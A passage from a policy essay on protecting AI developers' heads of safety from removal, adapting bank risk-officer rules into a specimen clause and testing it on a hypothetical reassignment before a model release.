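| Proposal | Post | Nearest thing to a removal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Schuett | Head of internal audit | Direct line to the board |
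| Gomez and colleagues | Head of internal audit | Direct line to the board, and separation from product and safety teams |
| Campos and colleagues | CRO and internal audit | Board oversight of senior management |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | CRO, as one option | Direct line to the board |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Officer responsible for the safety framework | Company must describe its protection for whistleblowers |
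| Anthropic, 2026 | Officer accountable for the safety framework | Ban on retaliation for good-faith reports |
| ARI | Officer responsible for the safety framework | Whistleblower protection and standing examiners |
| OpenAI | None | Whistleblower protection and a yearly audit |

A legislature would have to describe an independent post before adding a removal rule to the proposals from Anthropic and ARI. The officer who is "primarily accountable for the framework's implementation", in Anthropic's phrase, could be the head of research or even the chief executive. A removal rule might then protect the executive who wants to release a model instead of the one who objects.

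### What the bank rules take for granted

A removal rule at a bank relies on a supervisor who can examine the bank, a board that can refuse the chief executive, a clearly defined post, and a licence or penalty that makes the bank comply. AI developers have some of these, to varying degrees.

No American agency examines AI developers continuously, as supervisors examine banks, although the federal government can force a developer to withdraw a model. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the White House called on developers that month to submit advanced models for voluntary review, and imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw a model from public use. But officials who intervene model by model have no routine contact with heads of safety and might not notice if one left. The EU's AI Office is closer to a bank supervisor because it can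 demand documents and evaluate models, but it does not keep examiners at each company. Outside assessors now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but they do so under contract.

The boards vary more. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who defy him. Requiring the non-executive directors to vote on removing a head of safety would create a useful record, but it would rarely stop him from removing one. Few large banks have a shareholder that powerful, and the supervisor has usually vetted any who do exist.

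OpenAI's nonprofit parent had more legal power over the company's chief executive. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, after directors reportedly came to believe that he had withheld important information from them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Schuett is cautious about the reports on Altman and thinks it is hard to tell whether an internal audit function would have changed anything. But the episode shows that a board can have the right to overrule a chief executive and still be unable to do it. A board that failed to remove a chief executive might still be able to refuse to move a head of safety, which is a much smaller step. However, most of the nonprofit's directors now also sit on the company's board, which makes a refusal less likely.

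Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust offers another way to strengthen a board. The directors its trustees elect do not owe their seats to the chief executive or ordinary investors, so a rule could require at least one of them to approve the officer's removal. The trustees would be less suited to judge the removal because they rarely see the officer at work.

The post of chief risk officer (CRO) is the easiest part of the bank rules to meet, since a company can create one in a day. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a set of ratings, found that only Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer. It was unclear whether that officer helps make the company's decisions or independently challenges them, as a CRO should.

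Penalties would be harder to extend to AI developers. A bank that persistently defies its supervisor can lose its licence, but an AI developer does not need one. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, but it could not do so solely for removing a head of safety, because the EU's AI Act does not forbid that. Anthropic's 2026 proposal has a similar gap, because one of the safeguards it suggests would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report or giving an evaluator too little access. A legislature would have to add unapproved removals to the list.

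### A specimen clause

The clause below adapts the bank rules to AI developers. "The authority" is whichever agency the legislature chooses, and the law containing the clause would set the penalty.

> 1. *Post.* A developer must employ a head of safety ("the officer"), who assesses whether its models are safe enough to train, use inside the company or release. The officer must not run research, product or sales, and must have direct access to the board.
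>
> 2. *Removal.* A developer removes the officer if it dismisses them, suspends them for more than five working days, declines to renew their contract, moves them to another post, changes whom they report to, ends their role in reviewing models, or cuts their staff or computing budget by more than a quarter within six months. Paying the officer to resign also counts as removal.
>
> 3. *Approval.* A removal has no effect until a majority of the non-executive directors approves it. Before voting, the directors must read the developer's reasons and hear the officer without executives present. If the officer is resigning, the directors vote on the payment.
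>
> 4. *Notice.* At least five working days before the vote, the developer must send its reasons to the authority and the officer, with every written safety objection the officer has made in the past six months. The developer must report any other departure to the authority within one working day.
>
> 5. *Interview.* Within three working days of receiving a notice, the authority must offer the officer a private interview. No contract may restrict or penalise what the officer tells the authority.
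>
> 6. *Disclosure.* Within four working days of a removal or other departure, the developer must publish the date, which side proposed it, whether the directors approved it, and who holds the post now. The developer need not publish its reasons.

Most of this comes from rules that regulators have already tried. The broad meaning of "removal" draws on Luxembourg's notice procedure and Bahrain's former rule on "other changes". The prior vote comes from the EU's banking directive, the compulsory interview from Bahrain, and the four-day deadline from American securities law. The officer's hearing is an addition to the bank rules on board approval. A developer that suspects the officer of stealing secrets can still lock the officer out at once, because a suspension counts as a removal only after five working days, which is just long enough to give notice and call a vote.

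### A reassignment two weeks before a release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Monday 15 March. The developer's head of safety wants six more weeks of tests to find out whether the model could help a novice break into a power station's control systems. She has no evidence that it could. On Monday 1 March the chief executive makes her senior adviser on long-term safety, with immediate effect and at the same salary, and gives the review of the new model to the vice-president of research. Nobody has dismissed her, and because she has not reported a specific danger, California's whistleblower law may not protect her.

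Moving her to another post counts as a removal under the clause, and so would letting her keep her title but transferring the review. Unlike in a retaliation case, she does not have to prove why the chief executive did it. The vice-president of research cannot succeed her, because the head of safety may not run research.

The move cannot take effect that day. If the company sends its notice on 1 March, the directors can vote on Monday 8 March at the earliest, and she keeps running the review until then. With five non-executives on the board, the chief executive needs three votes. A founder who can replace the directors will probably get those votes. If a trust chose some of the directors, the result is less certain, and the hearing gives her a chance to tell the directors what the tests would show and that they would delay the release by four weeks, to 12 April.

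The authority receives the company's reasons and her written request for more tests on 1 March, and must offer her an interview by Thursday 4 March. An examiner who speaks to her that day can telephone the chair before the vote. A deadline copied from British banking would be much less useful because it would run from the day she stopped doing the job, so the form could arrive as late as 10 March, after the company had replaced her. But neither the notice nor the interview works if no agency has staff to read the letter, as is the case in the United States today.

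Internal auditors could start an unscheduled review of the reassignment, but Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid review with limited conclusions takes six to eight weeks. The auditors would report in mid-April at the earliest, a month after the release.

Disclosure works better. If the directors approve the move on 8 March, the company must announce it by Friday 12 March, the last working day before the release. Business customers could then hold off using the model, and journalists could ask who had finished the review. Disclosure doesn't require an examiner, but the company must expect a penalty if it stays silent or publishes something false.

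The model can still go on sale on 15 March. The clause protects the officer's post but gives her no power over the release, so the chief executive would not need to remove her first. The company could overrule her, release the model on schedule and propose her removal in April. To prevent this, the clause would also have to require the non-executive directors to hear any written objection she makes to a release and vote on it before the release goes ahead. They could still decide to release the model, but they could not later deny having been told about the missing tests.

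That addition would also have to cover use inside the company. ARI counts internal use as deployment because a model can become dangerously capable before the public has access to it. In the example, the company's own engineers may have been using the model since January, so a vote in March would come too late to affect that earlier use.

### Objections and replies

No American agency is ready to receive these notices. The White House has put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks of frontier models, while OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to do this work, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). CAISI would also struggle to hire. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) estimates that a draft House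 bill would give CAISI about $100 million a year, and she expects the cost of scarce experts to limit it more than the cost of computing.

Removal notices would add little to that workload. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each changed its head of safety every two years, the authority would hold two or three interviews a year. An examiner could begin by asking what the officer objected to, who answered and what they wrote. Only judging the objection itself would require a technical expert. New York's Department of Financial Services could ask these first questions once it begins to oversee developers.

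The authority would also need to know exactly when a company has to report. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. A removal is easier to define than an incident, because a list of personnel changes covers nearly all the cases. The list in the specimen clause would still cause arguments, for example over whether a company had cut the officer's computing budget or merely lent the computers to another team.

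Developers will object that the notices contain trade secrets. The head of safety's written objections might describe what an unreleased model can do, how the company trained it and how to defeat its safeguards, all of which would interest a foreign intelligence service. The clause therefore keeps the reasons and objections out of the public announcement. ARI would already exempt developers' confidential filings from freedom of information requests, and the authority could treat removal notices the same way. An examiner could read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices and take no copies.

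A developer should not decide alone what the regulator may see. Khan points out that an exemption for trade secrets and proprietary information can cover almost anything, and recommends giving the regulator a full version of the developer's reports so it can check the redactions. Confidentiality is an even weaker reason to withhold the public announcement, since the date a head of safety left is not a trade secret.

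A more difficult problem is that few people understand the work. Schuett finds few candidates with expertise in both AI and internal audit, and suggests teaching auditors about AI and AI governance experts about auditing. Khan notes that the skills needed to evaluate frontier models barely exist outside the companies. An examiner who interviews a head of safety may therefore have worked for her or hope to join her company. ARI would restrict examiners' moves to and from the developers they examine, but fewer experts will accept government jobs as the restrictions get stricter.

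Scarcity also helps the officer, because a developer that removes its head of safety may take months to find a good successor, while the officer can probably find other work quickly. But when candidates are scarce, companies are tempted to appoint someone from research, so the clause forbids the officer to run research at the same time. A researcher could still change jobs and then review a model he helped to build. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for auditors in that position, and a head of safety could have one too. At a small developer, though, this might exclude everyone who understood the model.

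The clause sets no fixed term and no list of permitted grounds for removal, to reduce the risk of entrenching a poor head of safety. That risk is arguably greater at an AI developer than at a bank, because the work changes so fast that an expert on one kind of test may be out of date two years later. The directors can remove the officer for any reason, including a simple loss of confidence, about a week after the chief executive asks them to. If an officer files alarming objections only to save her job, the copies that the company sends with its notice should help the authority to recognize this.

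The clause could also become a formality. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules are easier to enforce than general principles but go out of date faster and encourage box-ticking. They advise legislators to begin mostly with principles, such as a duty to develop frontier models safely, and to urgently build up regulators' expertise. A removal rule is a good candidate for an early exception because what counts as a dismissal doesn't change with the technology, whereas a rule that prescribed a particular safety test might be obsolete within a year.

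Directors can still give the officer a brief, token hearing and approve whatever the chief executive wants. The interview provides some check, because the authority can ask the officer whether the directors had read her objections and what they asked her. A legislature could also keep a broad duty to give the officer enough authority and resources, as the EU does for banks, to cover ways of sidelining her that the list of removals misses.

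The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has proposed narrowing such rules but would keep them for the eight largest banks. American developers may also cite this retreat as an objection, but a rule for developers would apply to only about five companies.

### What a company could adopt voluntarily

A developer's board could adopt these protections without waiting for legislation. At a single meeting, it could create the post, give only the non-executive directors the power to remove the officer, and promise to announce every departure. With no regulator to notify, the company could notify an outside assessor instead and allow the officer to speak to the assessor privately. Its contracts with both should state that these conversations do not breach confidentiality, because OpenAI's dispute with the safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 is partly about what one of them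 told an assessor.

A board can repeal its own promise as easily as it made the promise, even just before removing the head of risk. The developer could guard against this by giving another body a say over changes to the rule. That body could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, or, for Google DeepMind, the audit committee of its parent company, Alphabet. A founder who controls the votes can offer less protection, but could at least agree that any change to the rule takes effect only after six months.

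The company could also let others enforce the promise. California could fine the company a small amount for breaking the rule if it were part of the company's published safety framework. The officer could sue if the rule were part of her contract, which should set the damages in advance at a substantial sum, such as a year's salary. English courts will enforce such a sum if it is proportionate to a legitimate interest, and American courts generally require it to be a reasonable estimate of the loss.

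An internal auditor could then check each year whether the company had followed the rule. Gomez and colleagues consider governance audits the cheapest kind and the least disruptive to releases, because they consist mainly of interviews and reading documents. The auditor could compare the head of safety's staff and computing budget with the previous year's, read the minutes of any vote, and call anyone who had left. The head of audit would need the same protection from removal, because otherwise the chief executive could remove the auditor first and then the head of safety.

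Schuett argues that the first developer to set up an internal audit function would get most of the good publicity, and the first to adopt a removal rule might benefit similarly. Voluntary adoption could also make legislation more likely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state AI bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. No developer is known to have a removal rule, so a bill requiring one would now be among the demanding ones, but it would mirror industry practice if two or three developers had already adopted the rule.
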